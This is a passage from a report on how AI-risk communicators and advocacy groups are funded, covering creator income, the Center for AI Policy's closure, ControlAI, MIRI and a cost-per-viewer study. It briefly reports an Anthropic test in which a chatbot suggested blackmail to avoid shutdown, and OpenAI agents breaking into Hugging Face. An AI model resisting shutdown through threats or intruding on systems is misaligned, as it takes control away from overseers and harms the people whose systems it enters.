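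A successful newsletter may also receive support that its subscription income doesn't show. Fortune interviewed a writer with more than 15,000 subscribers who charged $5.50 a month or $50 a year. She said her income was comparable to her old salary at the Chicago Tribune, but Substack was also paying for her editor and giving her free access to a photo library.

Advertising requires a much larger audience. Spartz estimates that long YouTube videos earn $3 to $10 per 1,000 views, and that a sponsor might pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views, though he says the margin of error is wide. He thinks a view of a short clip is worth 10 to 100 times less. The table applies his rates to a target of $100,000 a year and adds Mowshowitz's consulting fee for comparison.

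| Source of income | Rate | Needed for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrons paying $5 a month | $51 each a year | 1,960 patrons |
| Advertising on long videos | $3 to $10 per 1,000 views | 10 million to 33 million views |
| Sponsorship of long videos | $30 to $70 per 1,000 views | 1.4 million to 3.3 million views |
| Advertising on short clips | $0.03 to $1 per 1,000 views | 100 million to 3.3 billion views |
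| Consulting | $1,000 an hour | 100 hours |

Trazzi's most popular TikTok clip had 1.4 million views, which would be worth between $42 and $1,400 at these rates, so he needed a grant even though he had found an audience. Shapira was earning $400 a month from advertising in February 2026 and estimated that he would need 25 times as many views to cover production costs, before paying himself.

Most people would have to combine several sources. For example, 500 patrons would bring in $25,500, and five million views at $5 per 1,000 would add $25,000. One sponsored video with a million views would add another $30,000 to $70,000, for a total of $80,500 to $120,500. That is a good living, but 37 to 58 per cent of it would come from a single contract.

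### What independence buys

An independent communicator can publish without anyone's approval. Mowshowitz covers each week's developments as they happen and corrects the online version later. Shapira can record an episode about someone's arguments even if that person declines to debate him.

Independence also allows people to say alarming things plainly. CeSIA toned down its website to look more institutional, whereas Shapira tells every audience that he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50 per cent. Such candid claims can still be inaccurate. Shapira admits that his estimate is imprecise and that anything from 10 to 90 per cent would be reasonable, yet he advised the Frame fellows to be explicit that the danger is "insanely high". Most of the fellows who had just given him their own estimates had put the chance between 10 and 40 per cent.

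Viewers who follow one person for years may act on what they watch. Several people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety partly because of Miles's videos. Spartz says that podcasters and makers of long videos can get their audiences to join a group or attend a protest, but that people who make only short clips rarely can. According to Trazzi, a video by the animator behind the channel Siliconversations led to about 2,000 emails to elected representatives from 80,000 views, more than ControlAI got from a collaboration with Rational Animations, which has a much larger audience. Trazzi attributes this to the whole Siliconversations video being about sending the emails, so the result may be due more to the request than to the animator's bond with his viewers.

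A communicator with no employer can also criticise AI companies without endangering colleagues' access to them. Trazzi raised money for a video about a hunger strike directed at Google DeepMind. Shapira has led chants at PauseAI protests and publicly challenged the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to debate him, so far without a reply. A think tank that needs meetings with these companies might reasonably avoid these activities.

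It is harder for communicators to criticise the people who pay them. Trazzi did publicly correct Abramovitch and Chen's figures for his work, even though Chen's organisation runs the site where Trazzi raises money. Shapira promises people who give $1,000 or more a private discussion group, early episodes and a chance to help shape the show. A viewer who gave $150,000 would have influence even without a discussion group. Sponsors create a similar problem for shows like Labenz's, because some of the companies that want to advertise to people who work on AI may deserve criticism.

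The field is so small that the same person can both apply for grants and help decide who gets them. Shapira told the Frame fellows in February 2026 that he was about to apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That April, as the fund's deadline approached, he encouraged *Doom Debates!* listeners to apply and said that he was one of the recommenders for the 2026 round. Although he was open about the role, a fellow who hoped to get money from the fund might still hesitate to criticise his show.

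### What independence costs

Nobody has to check an independent communicator's work before it appears. Mowshowitz says he cannot fully check every fact, because he writes quickly and keeps everything free, and that he isn't sure whether he makes too many errors or too few. He also lets sources take remarks off the record after making them, which newspapers normally refuse to do. He invites readers to point out mistakes, but by then others have read the email. If someone threatens to sue over a mistake, an independent writer has to find and pay for a lawyer, while an employee can usually turn to the organisation's lawyers.

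Aceso Under Glass' *Please support this blog (with money)* (2024) describes an independent blogger's lack of a safety net. The blogger, who is not an advocate on AI risk, had lost their biggest source of grants when the funder Lightspeed closed, and other past funders were a poor match for the work planned next. The blogger has to take time off for medical reasons and did not expect any grantmaker to pay enough to cover disability insurance, so readers' donations were in effect sick pay. The blogger asked two grantmakers whether they would give less if readers gave more, and both said the typical effect was zero.

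Independent communicators also lack a career ladder. Trazzi has raised money on Manifund for four projects: a series of 52 explainers and podcasts, a documentary, the TikTok channel and the hunger strike video. Two of these appeals were to finish work he had already begun. When Abramovitch and Chen calculated his costs, he had been posting clips for about 13 weeks, and his grant had covered four of those weeks. Each project may have made him better at the job, but none led to a more senior post, and he still had to apply for funding for the next one.

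The creator of Siliconversations has called YouTube a very lonely career, especially at the beginning. Hostile comments can make it worse. A fellow called Veronica, who explains AI on her channel Hey, AI!, asked Shapira how he coped with the abuse. He replied that he gets a couple of rude comments for every fifty kind ones, and that she would probably have a harder time because people online like to provoke women. His only advice was to focus on her mission and her supporters. An organisation could have someone else read the comments.

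The need for attention can change the work. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and hardly anyone watched. He then found another detail deep in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". He told an audience that this video reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. He did not invent the detail, but he chose it for its effect, and people who saw only the title might have thought it described a real event rather than a test.

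In a comment on Manifund, Spartz argued that a video 10 per cent better than its competitors might get ten times as many views. If he is right, creators who soften even one word of a title may lose most of a month's income. Veronica had noticed the same pressure on a smaller scale when she tried to present both sides without giving her opinion and found that people were less interested. Spartz has since moved from news about AI companies to stories about how AI might take over the world, because he thinks stories appeal to a more primitive emotion.

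Patrons and grants can relieve this pressure. Podcasts Distilled's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*, a summary of an interview with Miles, recommends them to creators who would rather be detailed and accurate than maximise views. Miles has made that kind of video, but over ten years his grants averaged only about $30,000 a year.

### The Frame Fellowship as a way in

The Frame Fellowship tries to help people through the difficult early period. Its founder, Akshyae Singh, who had turned down a six-figure consulting job to work on AI safety, started the programme with Chen. More than 150 people applied for the first round, which ran from January to March 2026, and 11 got places.

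Most of the fellows already had an audience or a career elsewhere. One reviewed books on TikTok, another had worked as a journalist in international newsrooms, and Veronica had helped build autonomous ships for the American navy. Janet Oganah, a former lawyer and government employee, had posted 247 videos about AI and work in 233 days. About 70 per cent of her viewers are women, while the Doom Debates audience is 96 per cent male. Recruiting people like her probably extends the reach of AI risk advocacy more than training another presenter for the audience that Shapira and Miles already have.

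The 11 fellows made 260 pieces of content, about three a week each, with an average of 27,000 views. At Spartz's rates, their seven million views would have earned a combined $21,000 to $70,000 in advertising if all were of long videos, or $210 to $7,000 if all were of short clips. The true figure should be between these estimates because fellows made both kinds, and few of them could have paid San Francisco rent from their share.

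Funding and contracts after the programme therefore matter more than views. Sixty per cent of fellows, or six or seven people, received them. Singh lists ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation among the programme's partners, and both later gave work to fellows. The organisers have not published what the other four or five fellows did next, or how much those with funding or contracts earned.

Fellows told the organisers that eight weeks was too short, so the second round lasts ten. Its 14 members started on 7 September 2026 and finish on 15 November, so there are no results yet. Six are attached to organisations such as the Center for AI Safety and MATS, and make content about their organisation's work or help it find an audience. These placements could lead to ordinary jobs, which would be more secure, but the fellows would no longer be independent.

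A larger programme could also train too many people for the same audience. Vince Sixsmith, who had built several large social media accounts before he joined the first round, told Shapira that many of the fellows were making similar things. Shapira had looked at their channels and agreed this was a risk. He suggested that each fellow concentrate on episodes nobody else would have made. That is good advice for an individual, but it implies that only a limited number of creators can earn a living from this subject.

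### Agencies, studios and longer grants

BlueDot's *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see* says that there is no clear way to make a living by producing content on AI safety, and that creators spend much of their time keeping their projects going. BlueDot proposes an agency that would arrange sponsorship, find editors and sound engineers, and handle legal work. It would also like to see places where creators can share equipment and work alongside each other, as researchers already do at Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI.

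An agency could do the work for many creators that each now does badly alone, but it would be hard to run as a business. If it took 15 per cent of a client's income, it would earn $37,500 a year from a show with Labenz's revenue but only $60 a month from Shapira's advertising, so it would prefer clients who had already succeeded. It would need a subsidy to help beginners. BlueDot points to Good Impressions, a marketing group that has its own funding so that fees don't exclude worthwhile projects.

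BlueDot's proposed content studio would make videos for AI safety organisations that have no one to make them. These organisations hesitate to hire outside creators, who may not understand the subject, and seldom have time to supervise them. The studio could also take commercial clients and spend the profit on videos it thought important. Its staff would have regular pay and an editor, but less freedom to criticise the field, because the field's organisations would be their customers.

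Some shared support already exists. Manifund, a registered charity, is the fiscal sponsor of Doom Debates, which means it receives donations on the project's behalf. Shapira's American donors can therefore deduct their gifts from tax, and he doesn't have to set up his own charity.

None of these services would give creators an income. Of the proposals, a fund for much larger grants would address insecurity most directly. It would support an excellent creator for years instead of months, as some funders do for promising researchers. BlueDot itself gave creators more than $200,000 in six months. At that rate it could pay four people $100,000 a year, though it hopes to triple the total.

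Earlier investors found it easier to start channels than to sustain them. In 2011 YouTube spent $100 million on nearly 100 original channels, but turning them into lasting businesses proved much harder, according to Tubefilter (2026). Companies called multi-channel networks then raised millions to back creators. The difficulties of these channels suggest that a funder should decide at the start whether it expects a channel to pay for itself eventually, and what it will do if that never happens. They don't show that a charity should refuse to support creators, because these channels were meant to make a profit.

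### People who stopped

Miles, Spartz, Labenz, Shapira and Mowshowitz are well known because they kept going, and first-hand reports from people who gave up are very hard to find. One reader told Abramovitch and Chen that anyone judging YouTube as an investment would have to include the channels that collapsed or never gained much of an audience.

The evidence only hints at how many there might be. Spartz says he has talked to perhaps 100 people in effective altruism who were making content or interested in it, while Abramovitch and Chen compared ten channels. Many of the others may never have started, and some may be doing well on a small scale. In *Making AI Safety Understandable to Everyday Audiences*, Celimon (2025) asked Manifund's donors for $15,000 for a new YouTube channel. With 42 days left to contribute, he had raised nothing towards the $500 minimum.

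A researcher could get a much better answer from Manifund's records, because its proposals remain public whether or not anyone funds them. The researcher could list every creator who asked for money in a given year and check two or three years later which of them were still publishing. Those who had stopped could be asked whether they ran out of money, found a better job or decided that the work was not doing any good.

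## Case histories of organisations that employ public advocates

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which closed in 2025, existed mainly to lobby Congress but also employed people to address the public. Organisations that close are usually better documented than YouTubers who stop posting, and CAIP is unusually well documented because its director published its monthly costs and named donors who had turned it down.

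### The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. At its launch, it promised to be explicit with policymakers about extinction. Its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants. Much of the original team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter, and Thomas Larsen, a co-founder and the first chief executive, left in the spring of 2024. Jason Green-Lowe, who had joined to write legislation, became executive director and also wrote all the funding applications until October 2024. CAIP did not reach its full size of ten people until January 2025.

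Three of the ten jobs were public-facing. A communications director dealt with journalists, a content lead ran the newsletter and podcast, and a national advocacy coordinator organised volunteers. In two years CAIP published 16 podcast episodes and 70 newsletters, and the newsletter had about 2,000 subscribers by the end. News outlets featured CAIP 46 times. Its staff also held 406 meetings with congressional offices, where their main proposal was compulsory safety audits for the most advanced AI systems. Three offices accepted CAIP's changes to draft AI bills, but none of those bills passed.

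At full strength, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) cost about $1.6 million a year, more than 90 per cent of which went on salaries and health insurance. Most of its money came from medium-sized and large donors, with some from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to its Manifund appeal, *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*. CAIP took no money from industry, and donations to it were not tax-deductible because it was a 501(c)(4) organisation.

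Raising money was easy in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. Green-Lowe found that it took about 80 hours to recruit a new employee and one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary, and he hired on that basis. In 2025 funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI were among the funders that gave nothing.

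In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, and Green-Lowe expected to lay off the whole team at the end of that month unless it raised more. The grants it still hoped for would have arrived too late to prevent layoffs, since FLI would not announce its decision until June and SFF would probably not pay until September or October. One private donor had pledged money to a companion charity that the IRS had not yet approved. Manifund was willing to pass on at least $50,000 if CAIP could raise it there, but was unsure it could handle the full $400,000 CAIP wanted, because Manifund is a charity and can send only a limited amount to lobbying groups. One reader of Green-Lowe's public appeal gave $10,000, which would have kept CAIP open for about two days.

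### Why CAIP's money stopped

Donors told Green-Lowe that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective route, or that third parties had advised against CAIP, but none gave him a specific criticism. He concluded that funders' staff came mostly from academic research and were more comfortable judging researchers, and that they had read too much into Larsen's departure. He also complained that the big funders had no written criteria for grants of this kind. He sent that complaint to the five largest institutional donors before publishing it, and he says their corrections did not affect his main point.

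One major donor described evaluating groups by how much good their favoured laws would do and how close those laws had come to passing. Green-Lowe thought this method should have helped CAIP, whose proposals were unlikely to pass but would do a great deal of good if they did. A bill with a 1 per cent chance of passing that would do 100 units of good is worth as much as a bill with a 50 per cent chance that would do two. If the ambitious bill's true chance is one in a thousand, it is worth only a tenth as much. Nobody can distinguish those two chances by talking to congressional staff, so a donor and an advocate could use the same method honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

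A former CAIP employee gave a more critical account of the closure, writing that the organisation had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Disagreements among staff about strategy also contributed to two founders leaving early, according to the employee. The employee at first assumed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. The employee still thought donors would support an advocacy group only if it had outstanding leaders and very experienced staff. The employee roughly estimated that 2.5 per cent of AI safety money, or $20 million a year, goes to direct advocacy, though the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent.

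The grant records fit the employee's revised view better than they fit a general bias against advocacy. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group with a bigger team and more conventional policy experience than CAIP. SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was also an early investor in Anthropic, yet SFF supported CAIP. This counts against some readers' suspicion that donors with shares in Anthropic did not want to pay for pressure on AI companies.

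One AI safety researcher thought the refusals should worry potential donors. Funders usually know things that outsiders don't, and they have good reason not to criticise an applicant publicly. If every major funder has declined, he argued, a small donor who gives is probably making a mistake unless she knows why they declined and disagrees. This is sensible advice, but at least one funder had relied on what third parties said about CAIP, so the refusals were not all independent judgements. Another reader pointed out that few CAIP staff had written anything on the forums that likely donors read, so its achievements were hard to check.

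In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy gave his personal view of public argument in general. He wanted people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to say so "loudly and repeatedly", because he considered lack of political will the greatest obstacle. But he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, for instance on chip export controls and AI companies' safety policies. That could be a reason to prefer lobbyists to video makers, but it does not explain why CAIP got nothing, since its staff spent much of their time in private meetings.

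Green-Lowe is right that written criteria would have helped him, at least by showing him what to fix. But the same informality had helped CAIP in 2024, when donors committed large sums after a single conversation. He took on ten people's salaries, relying on continued goodwill that no donor had promised.

The AI Policy Institute, a comparable group, is still operating and has a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026. About 55 per cent pays for core staff, 25 per cent for polling, research and events, and the rest for costs such as legal advice and offices. It is a charity, so gifts are tax-deductible, and it can show donors finished polls as well as meetings. Either might help explain why it has lasted.

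### ControlAI

ControlAI has grown while making more radical demands than CAIP did. In late 2024 it began briefing British MPs and peers and asking them to sign a statement that recognises a risk of extinction from AI. By early 2026 the head of this work had given more than 140 briefings. ControlAI says in its report on 2025 that about half of the lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign, and that it achieved its results with fewer than 15 people.

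According to the assessment *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about three full-time advisers in Britain gathered 125 signatures in sixteen months, or roughly 31 per adviser per year. The assessment also credits the team with taking the lead in bringing about two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill. It ranks the campaign among the fastest and cheapest it found in recent British politics and recommends further funding.

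The signatures are good evidence of skill at reaching lawmakers, who receive far more requests than they can answer. They are weaker evidence of influence on policy, because signing does not commit a lawmaker to vote a particular way, and lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse.

On 8 September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's support. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with the same aim. ControlAI wrote the British bill and advised on the American one, according to a *TIME* report quoted in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (sayerji, 2026).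 That article is hostile to the campaign and objects that neither sponsor's press material said who had written the text. Sobel did thank ControlAI in the House of Commons, and advocacy groups often draft bills for lawmakers, as CAIP had tried to do.

Staff and members of parliament told ControlAI early on that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Its advisers kept the word, and more than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026. CAIP responded to similar discouragement by asking for less. Its staff found that any mention of a ban or pause on superintelligence drew blank stares and quickly ended the meeting, so they did not ask for one. In 2025 Green-Lowe guessed that Congress would not seriously consider a unilateral moratorium without something like the protests against the Vietnam War. Sanders and Casar announced their bill the following year, after a summer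 of alarming incidents at AI companies. Two sponsors are far from a majority, but Green-Lowe's estimate of what a member of Congress might support was soon out of date.

ControlAI's public-facing jobs include the outreach to video makers described earlier, and it sees media coverage and briefings as parts of the same campaign. In the United States, it is a 501(c)(4) organisation, like CAIP. It also plans to expand in Canada and Germany, though the German work had hardly begun by the end of 2025. It reported in the Bundestag's lobby register that it spent no money or staff time on lobbying between February and December of that year, and it listed donations as its main source of income.

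According to the hostile article, ControlAI's only publicly named funder is the man who led Anthropic's first major investment round, a description that fits Tallinn. If Tallinn is the funder, ControlAI shares a donor with CAIP and may be just as exposed if he changes his mind. The connection to Anthropic doesn't appear to have softened ControlAI's message. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September 2026, Miotti replied that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

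### Researchers who took on a public role

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, focused on research for most of its existence before making communication its priority. The short book it planned in 2024 was published in 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI had difficulty finding communicators who shared its outlook, and it partly avoided this problem because it didn't have to recruit either man or teach him the subject. But the approach couldn't scale, since two authors can give only a limited number of interviews.

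Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book convinced one lawmaker, Casar, that AI could threaten human existence. He says this prepared Casar to react when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and when the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. Soares told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do.

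Neither source is impartial, since Mowshowitz is sympathetic to MIRI's argument and Soares was describing his own meeting. Still, the sequence suggests that a book might matter even if most voters never read it, because a few politicians read it before there is pressure to act and later know whom to call. The incidents probably did more than the book to bring representatives to the meeting, but without the book those representatives might have met someone else.

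Publicity also exposed MIRI to accusations. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, industry figures blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. An account in the name of the alleged attacker had posted about the book. The post is very weak evidence that reading the book caused the attack, but a research institute whose papers only specialists read would hardly ever face such an accusation.

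Palisade Research made a similar change on a smaller scale. When its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, turned from research to communication, he had to learn to explain AI risk without the field's jargon. He practised by telling strangers in bars, airports and taxis that he was an AI researcher and thought everyone might die, and found that most wanted to hear more.

Palisade also employs an advocate who works on policy, and in September 2026 it released interviews with current and former employees of AI companies about extinction. According to Zvi, most people who speak out in this way have already left their companies, because current employees face pressure from colleagues and sometimes lack permission to speak. An outside organisation can therefore publish what many people in the industry can't easily say. Palisade's experiments also give its communicators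 new material, and a researcher who ran an experiment can answer a sceptic's questions better than a presenter who read about it. However, sceptics may trust the experiments less once the people who ran them are campaigning.

80,000 Hours pays the presenter of its video channel, AI in Context, a salary. Unlike Drew Spartz's income, the presenter's doesn't rise or fall with each video, and unlike Liron Shapira, the presenter doesn't have to raise donations. Colleagues can also check a script before it goes out. But 80,000 Hours owns the channel, so a presenter who left over a disagreement about what to say would have to give up its subscribers.

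### Volunteers and unpaid staff

PauseAI and its American counterpart, PauseAI US, call for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI and rely on volunteers for much of their work. In 2025 PauseAI US was seeking funding and had at least 15 local groups, which ran information sessions and taught people to contact their representatives. Its national and local efforts had led to more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers.

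A few salaries can support a lot of volunteer work. If 15 groups each had ten volunteers who gave three hours a week, they would contribute 450 hours a week, about as much as 11 full-time staff. Donors may find that attractive, but it means a grassroots movement can grow very large while offering few careers. The paid jobs are mostly in training, coordination and administration, although PauseAI has also advertised for a content creator. Volunteers can join weekend protests, but few could attend a legislative hearing on a weekday morning.

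Volunteer groups also take time to build. Green-Lowe found that people are seldom committed enough to recruit others until they have spent several months learning about the issue. CAIP had built a network of AI safety groups at 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the autumn of 2025, but it ran out of money first. Some newer campaigns try to speed this up by paying organisers. One of them, Irreplaceable, pays $2,000 a week and does not name its donors, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*.

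AIGSI × AISGF pays no salaries, even to people who work there full time, according to its *Preventing AI from killing everyone*. The group spends all its funding on communication, such as advertisements, the running costs of a chatbot that argues about extinction, and copies of MIRI's book for influential people. It also gives free advice on strategy and communications to MIRI and the Center for AI Safety, both of which have paid staff.

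Unpaid labour has a cost, even if donors may like the idea that their whole gift buys advertisements. Suppose a group spends $100,000 on advertising and has two unpaid full-time workers who could each earn $60,000 elsewhere. The campaign's full cost is $220,000, including the $120,000 in wages the workers forgo. If it produces a million clicks, each click costs donors 10 cents, but the full cost is 22 cents. A group that pays salaries would look wasteful beside this one unless the comparison adjusted for the unpaid work.

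Only people with savings, a partner's income or another source of support can work full-time without pay. A group that relies on unpaid staff therefore can't recruit most of the people who would be good at the job, and may lose experienced workers when their circumstances change. But it has no payroll to meet. If donations stopped for three months, AIGSI × AISGF would have to cut its advertising but could keep its team, whereas CAIP in the same position had to let everyone go.

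### What the cases have in common

Seven or eight organisations are too few to show why some advocacy groups last and others close. CAIP and ControlAI differed in country, legal demands, leadership and luck, so nobody can attribute their different fates to any one of these. The cases also leave out groups that never raised enough to hire anyone, and they cannot show how common success is. But a single case can disprove a general claim, and the signatures ControlAI collected disprove the claim that politicians will not sign a warning about extinction. Individual histories can also show how an organisation got into trouble, and these do so on four points that affect anyone considering such a job.

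The number of funders can be a misleading guide to an organisation's financial security, though it is the first thing an employee would want to know. CAIP had several donors and approached many more, yet its income fell by over half in a few months. Small donors are less likely to withdraw all at once, but covering CAIP's budget for one year would have taken 160 gifts of $10,000.

Long-term funding matters especially in lobbying, because people in Washington come to trust a group only after years of contact. One potential donor to CAIP saw that his gift would therefore lose most of its value if the organisation closed anyway. He was willing to join a pact in which nobody paid unless the total reached a set amount. Manifund offers a version of this, since donors keep their money if a project misses its minimum. But CAIP's minimum was only $50,000, so donors could have met it and still seen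 CAIP close within weeks. To protect them, the minimum would have had to cover most of a year's costs.

An advocate's job security also depends on whether advocacy is the organisation's main work. Palisade also does research and 80,000 Hours also gives careers advice, which can attract donors who would never fund a campaign. The organisation can then survive a bad year for advocacy, although it might cut the public role first. ControlAI and PauseAI have no other programme to support them in such a year, but their advocates don't have to compete with a research team for money. An organisation like Palisade is probably safer for a communicator who can also do research.

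Freedom to speak depends less on the type of employer than one might expect. MIRI and ControlAI state their most alarming conclusions openly, and CAIP spoke frankly about catastrophe while asking for modest laws. It is less clear whether advocates can criticise their donors. In the discussion under lukeprog's posts, a critic of Open Philanthropy accepted that its staff were happy to work with people who criticised them, but thought that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give most of their money, was less tolerant. The grantmaker responded with a list of staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies, though he had to withdraw two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The list is evidence that grantees can attack AI companies, but much weaker evidence on whether they can safely attack Moskovitz.

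People who lose funding for political reasons may prefer to keep quiet. One organiser reports that in 2024 a fund cancelled a grant it had already committed to, for political reasons that the fund did not explain. The recipient did not go public and decided to cut ties with the AI safety community.

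## Cost estimates: what a dollar of public communication buys

Donors who turned down the Center for AI Policy had no agreed way to compare it with other projects, and few people have tried to estimate what any public advocate achieves per dollar. The most detailed attempt is *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a September 2025 study in which Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared video channels on AI risk. Their combined time for the study was about a quarter of one full-time job, so they published early and invited corrections, some of which changed a channel's result tenfold.

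### How the study counts viewing and cost

Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the view count and length of every video on a channel. To estimate how much of each video people watched, he talked to creators and settled on an average of one third. When creators sent him their own viewing data, he used that instead.

To estimate costs, he added production spending to the market value of everyone's time, including unpaid time. He then subtracted advertising and sponsorship income, because donors don't have to cover that part of the cost. Dividing viewing by net cost gives viewer-minutes per dollar, where a viewer-minute is one minute of content watched by one person.

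A minute of a confusing video may be worth less than a minute of a clear one, so the study converts viewer-minutes into quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM):

QAVM = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

- The audience weight is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world and higher for people with more influence or money. Most channels should get between 1 and 10.
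- Fidelity combines the importance of a message with how well the video conveys it. Robert Miles's average video scores 1, and a video scores 0.25 if four minutes of it are worth one minute of his.
- Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear. A funder who mainly wants viewers to change careers might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development.

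All three weights are judgements, and Abramovitch and Chen published their spreadsheet so that readers could substitute their own.

Subtracting income from costs can produce odd results. The study valued Nathan Labenz's time at twice what he paid himself, so it counted his podcast as losing $250,000 and divided the podcast's viewing by that amount. At his actual pay, the net cost would have been zero and the podcast's score infinite. Abramovitch acknowledged that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

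### Robert Miles's channel, step by step

The script estimated that people had watched Miles's own channel for 31.6 million minutes. At the assumed cost of $1 million, this gives

31.6 million ÷ $1 million ≈ 32 viewer-minutes per dollar

The study gives his audience a weight of 12. His fidelity is 1 by definition, and if his alignment is also 1, his score is

31.6 × 12 ≈ 379 QAVM per dollar

Michaël Trazzi complained that the study gave his YouTube videos a combined weight of 0.2, a sixtieth of Miles's, which confirms that Miles's was 12. The study reports that good channels produce 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. Miles would be above that range, but only because of the weight given to his audience.

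Miles replied with better data from his channel's statistics, which showed 46.4 million minutes of viewing. He then adapted the script to cover most of his videos for Computerphile, which the study had left out, and got another 97.3 million minutes. He also questioned the cost estimate, since his grants came to only about $300,000.

| Version | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Per dollar | Per dollar, with a weight of 12 |
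|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 31.6m | $1m | 32 | 379 |
| With his channel's own data | 46.4m | $1m | 46 | 557 |
| With Computerphile added | 143.7m | $1m | 144 | 1,724 |
| The same, counting only grants | 143.7m | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The figure in the last row is 15 times the figure in the first. It counts Miles's unpaid work as free, and neither of the last two rows includes whatever Computerphile spent making its videos. The third row is probably the best guide to what his work has achieved, but the second is closer to what a donor to his own channel would be paying for.

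### Comparison with advertising

YouTube charges about 3 cents to show someone roughly 15 seconds of a promoted video, or 12 cents a minute, so a dollar buys about 8 viewer-minutes. A 30-second advertisement in the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which is also about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen add that a donor could get 10 by paying people the world's average income of about $6 an hour to watch videos. None of these figures includes the cost of producing the videos or advertisement.

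Good channels seem 20 to 40 times as cost-effective as advertising, but that comparison uses weighted minutes for the channels and unweighted minutes for the ads. Without weights, Miles's first estimate of 32 is only four times the figure for a promoted video. The Super Bowl figure rises to 24 if Americans get an audience weight of 3, as the study suggests.

A donor could also pay YouTube to promote Miles's existing videos. The message would be the same, so the case for funding new videos depends partly on how much more valuable a view is when the viewer chose to watch. One reader said he would be shocked if advertisements reached equally good viewers, and Chen agreed that they don't by default.

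Paid promotion can also inflate a channel's score. Suppose a podcaster buys views of a two-hour episode at 3 cents each and every viewer leaves after 15 seconds. The podcaster actually gets about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, but if the script counts each view as a third of the episode, it will record 40 minutes per view, or 1,333 per dollar. Trazzi suspected that a couple of the podcasts in the study had bought views, because they had far too few likes for their apparent audience. Viewers of his own most popular podcasts watched only 12 per cent of an episode on average, so he thought the one-third assumption was too high for podcasts even without advertising.

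### Trazzi's challenge

Trazzi objected most strongly to the estimate for his TikTok clips. The study scored them at 18, and he calculated 389. He first described both figures as quality-adjusted, but he later compared the 18 with plain viewer-minutes per dollar, and that fits the rest of his data.

The study put Trazzi's costs at $24,000, or 12 weeks at $2,000 a week. Trazzi counted only the four weeks his grant had covered, or $8,000, which tripled his score. The rest of the increase, about sevenfold, came from viewing time. On the day he planned to publish, Abramovitch had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes. Trazzi was away from his computer and sent views instead, so Abramovitch estimated viewer-minutes by multiplying the views by an average clip length and an assumed share watched.

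Abramovitch refused to change the cost and said it should be $26,000, since Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks. He argued that if the study ignored unpaid work, creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while, although few could keep that up. Trazzi accepted the $26,000 figure for the sake of argument and gave a full count of 4.15 million viewer-minutes, or 160 per dollar.

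Abramovitch and Trazzi also disagreed about the weights. The study gave Trazzi's clips a combined weight of 0.1. Abramovitch said this was mostly because short videos reach a much less valuable audience, though he also thought that extracts from other people's interviews conveyed the message poorly. Trazzi replied that most of his viewing came from clips several minutes long and that 61 per cent of his audience was over 35. He initially rated the clips' fidelity at 0.9, then halved it after another reader pointed out that people on TikTok are mostly scrolling, which left a combined weight of about 1.

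| Inputs | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Combined weight | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 18 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Trazzi's viewing data, 13 weeks' cost | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| The same, with Trazzi's weights | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Trazzi's first reply, four weeks' cost | 389 | 1 | 389 |

Abramovitch was right about the cost and Trazzi about the viewing data. With both corrections, Trazzi's clips compare well with most of the alternatives in unweighted viewing minutes per dollar. Better data can't settle whether they are twice as good as an advertisement or as good as a successful YouTube channel, because that depends on the weights.

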